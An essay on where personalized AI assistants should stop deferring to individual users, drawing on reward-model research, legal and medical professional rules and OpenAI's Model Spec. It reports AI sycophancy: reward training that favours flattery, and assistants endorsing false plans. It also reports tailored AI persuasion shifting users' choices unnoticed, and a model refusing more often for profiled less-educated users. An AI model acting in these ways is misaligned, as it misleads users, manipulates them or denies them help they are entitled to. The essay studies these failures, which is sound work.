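# Where deference to individual users should stop in personalized AI assistants

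## What personalized assistants adapt to, and why that needs a limit

A personalized AI assistant is a conversational program whose answers change with what it has learned about the user. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now keep a memory across conversations, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). Two people who type the same question into one of them can get different replies, one brief and technical, the other long and full of analogies. The substance can differ too. For example, someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets meal plans without meat.

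Much of this adaptation is deference, which means doing or saying what the user prefers because the user prefers it. Few people object when an assistant gives short answers to someone who likes them. But people also like to hear that they are right, and an assistant can adapt to that preference through the same mechanisms. Developers and auditors therefore have to decide where deference should stop.

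### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A language model trained only to predict text can continue a question in many ways, many of them useless. Developers steer it with human judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read a question with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a function that takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$ that is higher for answers people tend to choose.

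Nobody supplies the numbers themselves. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, set out the standard way of getting them, which rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

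$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The developer fits the model by adjusting $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The developer can then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, or leave it unchanged, have it draft several answers and deliver the one with the highest score.

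Preference data record which answer a person chose, but not whether they chose it because it was accurate or because it was flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how, when people favour answers that go along with a question's premise, the reward model can come to give higher scores to agreement itself. Training against those scores can then amplify agreement with false premises.

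### Two routes to a personal answer

A conventional reward model pools everybody's choices. Lee and colleagues give the simplest case in which this fails. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another user prefers the reverse, and the pooled model scores the two answers about equally and suits neither person. One remedy is to give each user a separate score:

$$r_u(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + d_u(x,y)$$

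Here $u$ is the user, $x$ is the user's request with the conversation so far, and $y$ is a candidate answer. The shared reward, $r_0(x,y)$, is the same for every user. The user term, $d_u(x,y)$, is the amount, positive or negative, by which this user's score differs from the shared reward. Their sum, $r_u(x,y)$, is the score used to train the assistant or select the answer that user $u$ sees. Per-user reward adaptation means changing one user's score through $d_u$, based on that user's feedback, history or profile.

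*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model with this split. The model represents each answer as a long list of numbers and scores it along a small set of learned directions that all users share. Each user's weights on those directions are the sum of a population part and a personal deviation, and only that user's choices shape the deviation. Weights can be negative, so a quality that raises an answer's score for one user can lower it for another.

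The shared reward, $r_0$, also comes from people's choices. It captures the preferences the population has in common, which need not favor what is true or good for anyone. If most users like flattery, $r_0$ will reward flattery, so it protects accuracy only if someone designs it to.

The other route leaves the scores alone and adds information about the user to the text the model processes before it answers. This information may include memories of past chats, a profile, or a standing instruction, which is a preference the user states once and the assistant applies to later conversations. Small changes in wording can determine how heavily the model relies on this material. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives two sets of sample instructions for using a list of memories. Under the milder set, the model should use a memory only where it helps. The aggressive set makes a personalized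 answer the primary goal and lets the model leave out a memory only if it is completely unrelated and forcing it in would mislead.

Commercial products personalize mostly by giving the model context about the user. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding user information to the prompt as the typical method in deployed systems. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) reports that developers who retrain a model usually do so for a domain or a segment of users, seldom for one person. ChatGPT can adapt extensively through context alone. Its custom instructions apply to every new conversation until the user changes or removes them, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). Its memory no longer depends on the user saying "remember this". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in June 2026, describes a background process that reviews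 many past conversations and keeps a running summary of the user. It gives "I'm vegetarian" and "don't bring up Stan again" as examples of preferences ChatGPT should follow. In May 2026, OpenAI had changed the default model to draw more on past chats, uploaded files and, for users who connect it, Gmail, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*.

Users can inspect and correct some of this, though OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the visible summary may omit information the system uses. The page also says that turning off memory or personalization does not turn off certain safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

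Assistants also adapt to feedback. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes how ChatGPT asks users whether they like its personality and adapts its manner to their replies. The formula is useful even when a product has no explicit $d_u$, because an instruction to be brief has much the same effect as a negative user term on long answers. In either case, someone has to decide which differences between the answers users get may rest on preference alone.

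### The case for personalization

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the fullest argument for adapting to individuals. Training on pooled ratings aims at an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like directness and 40% like careful caveats, the pooled model learns directness, and the 40% get a poor fit every time. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a poor fit on all three. Raters are also disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, so the pooled model applies their norms to everyone else. Gârbacea also argues from autonomy that people should define their own preferences rather than receive a dominant group's. The paper cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.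 Gârbacea uses the theorem as motivation rather than proof, and concedes that its formal conditions do not carry over to reward models.

Critics reply that personalization makes systems harder to hold to account, and that a detailed profile of a person can be used to manipulate them. Gârbacea answers the charge of manipulation by arguing that pooled training manipulates too, by making everyone more alike. That answer is weak because anyone who tests a uniform system can find its bias, whereas a slant that appears for one user may be visible to nobody else.

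How much people gain is also less certain than the argument makes it seem. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification tasks. Kirk and colleagues instead had 530 people from 52 countries hold blind conversations with four models, including one tuned on ratings that the same participant had given two years before. On a 100-point scale, participants rated that model 5.8 points higher than an off-the-shelf model. A model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.3 points higher than the off-the-shelf model, so tuning on individual ratings added only about 1.5 points. Putting a description of the user in the prompt did worse than no personalization, largely because it produced shorter answers.

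Eldagla and colleagues found even less. After they fitted their model to real preference data, setting every user term to zero changed its accuracy on unseen choices by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. The method did recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, so it can detect strong ones, but it may have missed subtler ones.

Personalization still has value. In an OpenAI demonstration, a user asks what to buy for an underwater flash, and ChatGPT names a compatible part instead of giving a generic checklist because it has the user's camera and housing on record. This benefit comes from facts about the user's equipment, so it would remain even if the assistant gave no weight to what the user likes to hear.

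### When the preference is for good news

Suppose a 58-year-old user has $400,000 in savings and wants to put 60% of it ($240,000) into one stock. She will need $150,000 in three years. She has told the assistant to stop warning her, and she gives cautious answers a thumbs-down.

Her case is not exotic. Rahman and colleagues report that more than 200 million people ask generative AI for financial advice every month, and that since June 2026 ChatGPT has let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". Her request to stop the warnings is a standing instruction, and it reaches the model as context. Her thumbs-downs are the kind of feedback from which a developer could fit a user term. With invented numbers, the effect might look like this:

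| Candidate answer | Shared reward $r_0$ | User term $d_u$ | Her score $r_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that a fall in this one stock could cost her much of her savings | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calls the plan safe | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 |

The shared reward is higher for the warning, but her user term reverses the order, so a system that selects by $r_u$ delivers the reassurance. The gap of 1 also implies that she would choose the reassuring answer 73% of the time, so the score may predict her preference well. The same arithmetic would have been harmless if the two answers had differed only in length or warmth, but $d_u$ does not distinguish a preference about tone from a preference for pleasant falsehoods.

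*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines inappropriate agreement as endorsing a claim, plan or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. This is the harmful form of sycophancy, and it excludes agreeing with people who are right. The paper also measures how much human choices favor agreement in three public datasets. In two of them, the preferred answer was more validating than the alternative more often than it was less validating, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which its makers designed to capture diverse values, the margin was 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three.

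So people in general do not simply vote for flattery, but the exceptions matter more here. Among votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the margin rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. It was also larger when the stakes were high than when they were low, though another dataset showed the opposite. Users who signalled little openness to disagreement leaned further towards validation. An average across users hides these differences, but a user term is meant to capture them. The same researchers found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

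On a kinder reading, the woman may understand the risk and be tired of hearing about it. "Stop warning me" can mean that or "tell me it's fine", and repeated thumbs-down ratings are consistent with either.

Gârbacea proposes limits on what may adapt. Style, tone, length and format may follow the user, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety-critical information stay the same for everyone. The limits depend on whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects others. They rule out calling the plan safe, since that is false, but they are much less clear about whether the assistant may leave the warning out. Emphasis is on Gârbacea's list of things that may adapt, an omission can be a matter of emphasis, and most of the loss would fall on the woman herself. The rule on safety-critical information doesn't settle the case, because it is disputed whether a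 warning about her savings counts as safety-critical.

Changing the emphasis of an argument can also influence people's decisions. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three comparably viable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their circumstances and values, but kept the recommendation and evidence the same. With tailoring, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailoring did not detectably change participants' opinion of the AI, which suggests that satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the influence.

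### Autonomy and paternalism

If the assistant keeps warning her for her own good, it goes against her stated wish about her own money. This is paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's benefit. The objection to paternalism rests on autonomy, a person's standing to run their own life by their own judgement. Autonomy involves both having one's decisions respected and keeping the capacity to form, examine and change one's preferences. The two usually go together, and Gârbacea stresses the second when discussing the dangers of personalization. If the assistant stays silent, it respects the woman's instruction but may also deprive her of what she would need to reconsider.

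In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic case against paternalism, John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to compel them. He allowed an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility and the man is capable of judging it, others owe him a warning rather than force, and should then let him decide for himself. The example gives little help with someone who has asked not to be warned, since the man on the bridge had made no such request.

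The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exception into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism, most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference only when a person's harmful choice is substantially non-voluntary, for example through ignorance or confusion, or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism permits interference even with a competent adult's fully voluntary choice. It is at most soft paternalism to ask the woman whether she has considered where the $150,000 will come from if the stock halves. Refusing to discuss the purchase purely to protect her, after she has shown that she understands the risk, would be hard paternalism.

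The line is easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes a choice can call it ill-informed. Feinberg's safeguard was to require riskier and less reversible acts to be more voluntary before others stand aside. Mill and Feinberg were also thinking mainly of law and force, but an assistant cannot stop the woman from calling a broker. Because it can only speak, stay silent or decline to help, its paternalism is milder and its deference is harder to notice.

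Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers are the natural comparison because they too serve one client at a time, know more than the client about the matter, and may not simply obey. A surgeon need not perform an operation just because a patient demands it, and a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. A shop assistant also serves one customer at a time, but has far less duty to ask whether the purchase is wise. The professions have written rules on when to refuse, what to disclose and how to check that advice fits the person, and in many of these relationships the law adds a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the client's interest. Each of these rules can be the basis for a candidate principle, a proposed limit on per-user reward adaptation that is open to revision wherever an assistant's position differs from a professional's.

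## Deciding which questions are the user's to settle

Before deciding how far an assistant should follow a preference, a developer has to determine whether the matter is the user's to settle. The woman with $400,000 in savings can decide whether to buy the stock, but not how likely it is to fall. Most preferences are harder to classify than these two, and professionals who serve individual clients have had to classify many of them.

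### Objectives and means in legal practice

Lawyers have the most explicit rule. Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state follows in some form, requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and to consult the client about the means. Under the rule, the client always decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

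The US Supreme Court has drawn a similar line under the Constitution. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), a man appealing a robbery conviction wanted his court-appointed lawyer to argue several points the lawyer thought weak, and the lawyer left some of them out. The Court held that counsel need not raise every nonfrivolous point a client asks for, because the best arguments get lost in a brief that includes everything.

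*McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) had the opposite outcome. Prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family. McCoy insisted that he was innocent and had been out of the state. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and hoped to spare him a death sentence, so he told the jury that McCoy was the killer, over McCoy's objections. The jury sentenced McCoy to death anyway, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a new trial. The lawyer's plan may well have been the better way to keep McCoy alive, but a defendant may care more about not confessing to killing his family than about improving his odds, and the Court left that choice to him.

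In *Jones* the lawyer chose how to pursue a goal the client shared, whereas McCoy's lawyer replaced his client's goal with a different one. McCoy's objection also mattered. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), the defendant neither agreed nor protested when his lawyer explained a plan to concede guilt, and the Court let the concession stand. None of these rulings gave a client authority over the evidence. McCoy could make innocence the goal of his defense, but his lawyer could still tell him that no jury would believe it.

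An assistant has a weaker claim than a lawyer to control the means, because a lawyer has to make the argument herself and owes duties to the court as well as to the client. An assistant usually hands over a draft that the user can rewrite. If a tenant wants her third-best argument at the top of a letter to her landlord, the assistant can tell her it is a weaker opening and then write the letter her way. Even a lawyer's control over the means is contested. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result in *Jones* but thought that, as a matter of ethics, a lawyer should argue any non-frivolous claim the client insists on.

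The official commentary on Rule 1.2 also allows a client to authorize a lawyer in advance to take particular steps without asking again, which is close to a standing instruction. The lawyer may rely on that permission until the client withdraws it or circumstances change materially. On the same terms, the woman's "stop warning me" would apply to the plan she had in mind when she wrote it, and would lapse if she lost her job or doubled the size of the purchase.

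### Four ways for a doctor to treat a preference

Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship in a 1992 article in *JAMA*. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the patient's values, and therefore in how much weight a stated preference carries. For example, a patient with early breast cancer might have a choice between a mastectomy and a smaller operation followed by weeks of radiotherapy, with similar chances of survival. She says she wants whichever is over sooner.

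In the *paternalistic* model, doctor and patient share an objective standard of what is best, so the doctor can apply it and needs only the patient's assent. The doctor recommends the smaller operation because it preserves the breast, and the patient's remark about speed has little effect on that advice. In the *informative* model, the patient is assumed to know her values already and to lack only facts. The doctor explains survival rates, side effects and recovery times, and carries out the mastectomy if the patient chooses it.

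The *interpretive* model assumes that people's values are often half-formed and in conflict. The doctor asks the patient why speed matters to her. The patient may be afraid of losing a new job, and might choose differently if her employer gave her time off. The decision is still hers, but the doctor treats her first statement as evidence, but not proof, of what she wants. In the *deliberative* model, which the Emanuels preferred, the doctor also argues about which health-related values the patient ought to hold, perhaps telling her that she is giving work too much weight.

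An assistant that obeys every thumbs-down follows a poor version of the informative model, because it acts on the preference without first making sure that the user has the facts. The problem with the deliberative model is scale. A doctor who argues for particular values influences a few thousand patients, who also hear from other doctors, but a widely used assistant would press the same values on millions of people. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which tailored arguments made participants more likely to reconsider how they ranked stocks, suggests that an assistant could do this effectively. The interpretive model fits most requests best, because it lets an assistant question a preference without supplying a replacement.

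### Paying for advice or placing an order

Financial regulation lets clients choose how much of a professional's judgment they get. In Britain and the European Union, a firm that gives advice must check that its personal recommendation suits the client. In execution-only service, the client decides and the firm carries out the order. For a simple product such as a listed share, the firm need not check whether the client understands it, provided the client started the transaction and the firm has warned that it is not checking. For complex products, the firm must at least ask whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, even if the client wants no advice.

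Chatbot users don't sign up for either execution-only service or advice, and a conversation can move from one to the other within two messages. If the woman asks how to place a $240,000 order, she is in much the same position as an execution-only client, and the assistant can explain order types without questioning her decision. If she asks whether the plan is sound, she is asking for advice, and her dislike of cautious answers should not affect the reply.

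Her instruction to stop the warnings most resembles a client's choice of execution-only service, which brokers accept every day. But a broker who recommends a share based on a client's circumstances has the duties of an adviser, even if the broker calls the service execution-only. Likewise, while an assistant is withholding warnings at the user's request, it should not offer reassurance.

### Tiers and levels of authority for AI

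Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed sorting limits on personalization by who sets them. The framework has three tiers:

- **Tier One** holds immutable restrictions on output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that supplies the model must enforce them.
- **Tier Two** holds optional restrictions and requirements, which the model's supplier or the company building the application chooses. One example is a requirement to present several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal.
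- **Tier Three** holds whatever the user wants within the first two.

A lower tier can't override a higher one, so a user can't personalize an assistant into giving bomb-making advice that its supplier has ruled out. The assistant should usually refuse a Tier One request, while a careful warning or an offer of support may be enough at Tier Two.

The revised version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), describes the same structure, with organizational bounds set inside legal ones and the remaining choices left to the user. It allows for differences between organizations' bounds. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Users might have complete freedom over reading level and style, since these choices create few risks to others.

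This settles who may set a limit but gives much less guidance on what the limit should be. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond putting illegal content in Tier One, they leave open which principles belong in each tier. The gap is widest where the main risk is to the user. Tier One is unlikely to cover telling the woman that her plan is safe, and she would bear most of the harm, so whether she can get that answer depends on what a company puts in Tier Two.

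OpenAI (2025) made finer distinctions in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The document gives each instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Where it comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary these rules by product or by the user's age | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
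| Developer | Businesses building on the model, plus some defaults | Higher levels; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults | Higher levels; users and developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Anything above, including a hint from context or the user's history |

The difference between the bottom two levels matters most for personalization. A user can override a guideline implicitly, as when a request for a realistic pirate produces one who swears, but overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places tone and style among the guidelines and truthfulness and objectivity among the user-level defaults, so that factual standards don't drift unless someone asks for the change.

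OpenAI also commits that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, customization, personalization and localization will never override a principle above guideline level, except for legal compliance. Under that rule, the woman's thumbs-downs could make a warning shorter or gentler but could never turn it into "this is safe". OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the rule but doesn't require it, so an investment app running on the same model could be less strict.

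Explicit instructions are harder to classify. Suppose a user writes "always tell me my plans are safe" in her custom instructions. This is an explicit instruction, which can override a user-level default, but it is also customization, which must not override one. A sensible way to reconcile the two provisions is to ask whether the user knows what she is getting. Someone who requests a speech for a debating club arguing that the Earth is flat won't mistake it for the assistant's assessment. A standing instruction to reassure the user still affects answers months later, when she may sincerely want to know whether a plan is safe and may have forgotten the setting.

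OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the present order of authority to September 2025, when the company raised the top level, until then called "platform", above system rules. An update in August 2026 mainly covered teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. The version of 29 October 2026 reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. It also dropped most of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how a model should use memories and past conversations to infer what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

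Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The red-line principles, which contain the personalization commitment, had not changed either. Under a new passage, the model should neither obey literally nor privately decide what someone "really" wants. It should raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. This is close to the Emanuels' interpretive doctor. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

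### What users want personalized

Few of these proposals rest on evidence about what users would choose. In the spring of 2025, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues collected some for *Personalization in Practice*. They showed 1,200 people in the United States 20 questions each, from a set of 60, and asked whether a chatbot should tailor its answer using what it already knew or had inferred about the person. The share who wanted tailoring was highest, at 66%, for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" and lowest, at 21%, for two questions about Python code.

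| Type of question | Share for which people wanted personalization |
|---|---|
| Travel | 56.5% |
| Health | 41.1% |
| Legal | 31.1% |
| Subjective | 47.7% |
| Objective | 33.8% |

The gap between subjective and objective questions is in the direction the professional rules would suggest, but it is modest. Participants also disagreed with one another. When asked to write a personalization rule for a chatbot, 22% wanted no personalization on work topics and 9% wanted it only for work. Many of the rules were too vague to act on, which supports the interpretive model's assumption that people often can't state their preferences in advance.

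In the second part of the project, 800 people pasted the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the answers. Wang and colleagues compared what people wanted with what the chatbots did on seven questions that also appeared in the survey. The chatbots generally personalized more than people wanted, except on cuisines and dating apps. For example, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people. The measure was rough. It counted any recommendation outside the five most common as personalized, so some of the apparent excess may have been ordinary randomness.

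After looking at what ChatGPT had stored about them, 91% of participants said they would keep using its memory, but only 26% chose to keep it on at the end of the study, after seeing personalization in practice. A developer who treats the memory setting as consent to every kind of adaptation is therefore relying on a choice that many people would reverse once they saw the results.

The survey can't settle who should have authority, because it measured where people want tailored answers, and people can want tailoring for reasons unrelated to deference. For example, a user who tells the assistant she has kidney disease has good reason to want a health answer that accounts for it. The answer should change because of that fact, whether or not she likes the result.

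### Sorting ten preferences

The professional rules and the AI proposals together support a candidate principle that per-user reward adaptation may cover the user's goals, tastes and acceptable risks to self. It would not cover what is true, how likely a harm is or what happens to other people. Rule 1.2(a) and *McCoy* support including goals. Tastes roughly match OpenAI's guideline level, and acceptable risks roughly match what an investor may decide alone.

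To apply the principle, we can imagine two users in identical circumstances who want different things. Any part of the assistant's answer that may properly differ between them is the user's to settle. The table applies this test to ten preferences.

| Preference | Who settles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone: "be gentle with me" | User settles | This is taste. A gentle report on a weak novel still has to convey that it is weak. |
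| Length and technical detail | User settles | This is taste too, and the user can always ask for more. |
| Religious framing: "answer from within my faith" | User settles | The values are the user's own. They can shape advice on living with an illness but not a description of what a drug does. |
| Life goals: "time with my children matters more than pay" | User settles | This is an objective in the sense of Rule 1.2(a). |
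| Risk appetite: "I can live with big swings" | User settles within limits | The user decides how much risk to accept, but not how large the risk is or how much loss she can afford. |
| Warnings: "don't keep repeating them" | User settles within limits | She can stop the repetition of a risk she has understood. A new risk or a change in circumstances reopens the matter. |
| Political perspective: "argue this from the left" | User settles within limits | She may choose which case to hear, but the assistant should not present it as the whole picture. |
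| A disputed fact: "vaccines cause autism, so agree with me" | Not adjustable | The evidence is the same for everyone. Where experts really disagree, every user should learn that they do. |
| A dosage: "round it up so it works faster" | Not adjustable | The safe dose depends on things like age, weight and other medicines, and wishing for more doesn't change it. |
| Risk to others: "I drive fine after three drinks" | Not adjustable | The people on the road have not agreed to bear the risk. |

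"Not adjustable" means that a user's preference alone can't change the content. The dosage should still differ between an adult and a child, and the assistant can explain the vaccine evidence patiently to one user and briskly to another. What an assistant must say about a risk and when it should refuse to help are separate questions with their own professional rules.

The middle group will cause most of the trouble because each entry mixes something the user controls with something she doesn't. Risk appetite is the clearest example. The woman can sincerely say that she doesn't mind large losses and still need $150,000 in three years. If a user profile combined her attitude and her finances into a single number for "risk tolerance", an assistant could mistake her willingness to take losses for an ability to afford them. A developer should store attitude and finances separately, since only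 the attitude is a preference.

### Objections to the sorting

An adult who pays for an assistant might reasonably resent the developer deciding which questions are hers to settle. If she wants an assistant that cheers her on, a developer that refuses to supply one treats her as unfit to choose her own software. OpenAI gives avoiding paternalism as a reason for placing as many instructions as possible at guideline level.

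For the bottom group in the table, the objection is mostly wrong. An accurate account of the risk doesn't override or steer her choice, since she can still buy the stock. If anything, a false account would interfere more, because she would be choosing a plan that doesn't exist. The objection doesn't apply to drunk driving because the limit protects other people.

The objection does apply to the middle group. If a user has understood a risk, has said so, and finds each reminder distressing, any further warning rests on someone else's view of what is good for her. Patients are allowed to decline information about their prognosis, so even whether to know something is sometimes the user's decision. This is a good reason to keep the limits on that group narrow, and to apply them more strictly to false statements than to silence.

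The other objection is that developers decide for themselves what counts as a settled fact or an acceptable political perspective. In law and medicine, courts, legislatures and licensing bodies set many of the boundaries, and a client can complain to someone other than the professional. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of the social good, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level, so it prefers a published chain of command. But a developer already does a good deal of adjudicating when it makes objectivity a protected default and then decides what is objective on gender medicine or the origins of a pandemic.

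OpenAI does more than most companies would have to. It publishes the Model Spec, takes public feedback, and says it aims to optimize answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. Anyone on its staff can propose changes, but an internal group approves them. Competition helps a little because users who dislike one developer's boundaries can try another's, but it also rewards developers for leaving flattery up to users.

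A developer can reduce the problem by labeling a question "not adjustable" only when its answer can be checked or there is a clear risk to others, by saying when experts disagree, and by publishing the list of non-adjustable questions with reasons so that outsiders can dispute particular entries. Somebody still has to rule on the disputed entries, and at OpenAI, company employees make the final decision.

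## Refusing a request, and what is owed after a refusal

A client may have the right to make a decision but need someone with the right skills to carry it out, and that person may sometimes refuse. Doctors and lawyers refuse on different grounds, but both professions regulate how their members refuse and what they must do next.

### What a patient can refuse but not demand

The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005). Leslie Burke had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually stop him swallowing but leave his mind clear almost until the end. He feared that doctors would decide his life was no longer worth living and withdraw the tube feeding he would need to stay alive. A High Court judge sided with him, reasoning that if an informed patient wants a treatment, that settles whether it is in the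 patient's best interests. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, appealed, partly because this seemed to oblige doctors to provide whatever patients asked for.

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision. A capable patient may refuse any treatment, even a life-saving transfusion, but he cannot insist on receiving one. The court endorsed a process in which the doctor decides which treatments would bring overall clinical benefit and explains the risks and benefits of each. The patient then accepts one or none, for any reason or no reason. If he wants a different treatment, the doctor should discuss it and, if still unconvinced, offer to arrange a second opinion.

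Burke lost the case, but the judgment gave him the protection he wanted. A doctor who stopped feeding him in order to end his life, against his stated wish, would have no defence to a charge of murder. The hospital took on the duty to feed him when it accepted him as a patient, and his wish only reinforces that duty. But in the last stage of life, when tube feeding may no longer prolong life and can hasten death, a patient can't compel a doctor to provide it.

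A 2023 Court of Appeal case was a harder test of the rule. A quadriplegic prisoner, known as JJ, wanted boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps. His healthcare provider refused because he might choke to death and its staff might then face prosecution. JJ was willing to take the risk, but the court ruled for the provider. Most people can eat a biscuit against medical advice, but JJ could not feed himself, so the refusal worked as a ban. Declining to help someone is closer to stopping him when he has no other way to get what he wants.

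Under the GMC's professional guidance, *Decision making and consent*, a doctor who doubts a requested treatment should, before refusing, ask why the patient wants it, what they think it involves and what they expect from it. The answers may reveal a need that the treatment would meet. If they don't, the doctor should refuse the request.

*Medically ineffective interventions*, part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, says that physicians need not offer care that cannot reasonably be expected to achieve its intended benefit or the agreed goals. It also warns that "futile" has no universal definition, because its meaning depends on what the patient is trying to achieve. For example, three more days on a ventilator may be pointless for one patient but matter a great deal to another whose daughter is flying home. A patient's goals can therefore change whether a ground for refusal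 applies, but simply insisting on the treatment cannot.

### Refusing on grounds of conscience

Doctors may also decline to provide an effective treatment they consider immoral. The GMC's *Personal beliefs and medical practice* lets doctors opt out of a procedure, but not refuse it only to particular patients. For example, a doctor may decline to prescribe contraception at all, but may not prescribe it only to married women. Doctors also may not withhold life-saving treatment in an emergency because of their personal beliefs.

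Doctors have less freedom to refuse when the patient has few alternatives. According to the AMA, a physician's obligations are stronger toward an established patient, when delay would do serious harm, or when the patient cannot reasonably reach another qualified doctor. The GMC's *Revised Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance draft for consultation* (2026) goes further and would require the doctor to provide the treatment if no reasonable alternative provider is available, unless the law gives a right to object, as it does for abortion and in vitro fertilization. The consultation closed on 11 June 2026, and the GMC then began reviewing the responses, according to its page on the review, *Personal beliefs and medical practice* (2026).

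Conscience is a poor ground for an assistant's refusals. The conscience exemption in medicine protects the integrity of one doctor among many who hold different views, whereas a developer's moral objection applies to all of its users at once. The rule that doctors may not refuse some patients what they provide to others applies much better to assistants. It matters more for a personalized assistant than for a doctor because the assistant has a profile of the person asking.

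In 2024 Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three language models the same factual questions with and without a short invented biography of the user. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, declined about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and under 4% when there was no biography. Newer models have since replaced those three, but any system that conditions its answers on a user profile could develop the same fault.

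### Crime, frivolous claims and false evidence

Lawyers' grounds for refusal mostly protect other people and the courts. Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2* follows closely, forbids lawyers to counsel or assist conduct they know is criminal or fraudulent, but allows them to discuss the legal consequences of any course a client proposes. The official commentary, quoted in the UMKC School of Law's *Counseling or Assisting Illegality or Fraud*, distinguishes analyzing questionable conduct from recommending the means of committing a crime. For example, a lawyer may tell a client that hiding assets from a divorce court is fraud and explain the penalty, but may not advise the client on where to hide them.

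The ABA's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) counts willful blindness as knowledge, so a lawyer cannot avoid "knowing" about a crime or fraud by not asking. If the facts make it highly probable that a client wants help with either, the lawyer must inquire further. In 2023 the ABA added a general duty to inquire to Rule 1.16, which governs when lawyers must or may stop acting for a client. The ABA's *Report to the House of Delegates* (2023) explains that lawyers' unwitting part in money laundering prompted the change. How much a lawyer must ask depends on the risk. For example, a lawyer needs to ask new questions when a client who has always bought local property with a loan from a local bank now wants a chain of out-of-state companies funded through the lawyer's trust account.

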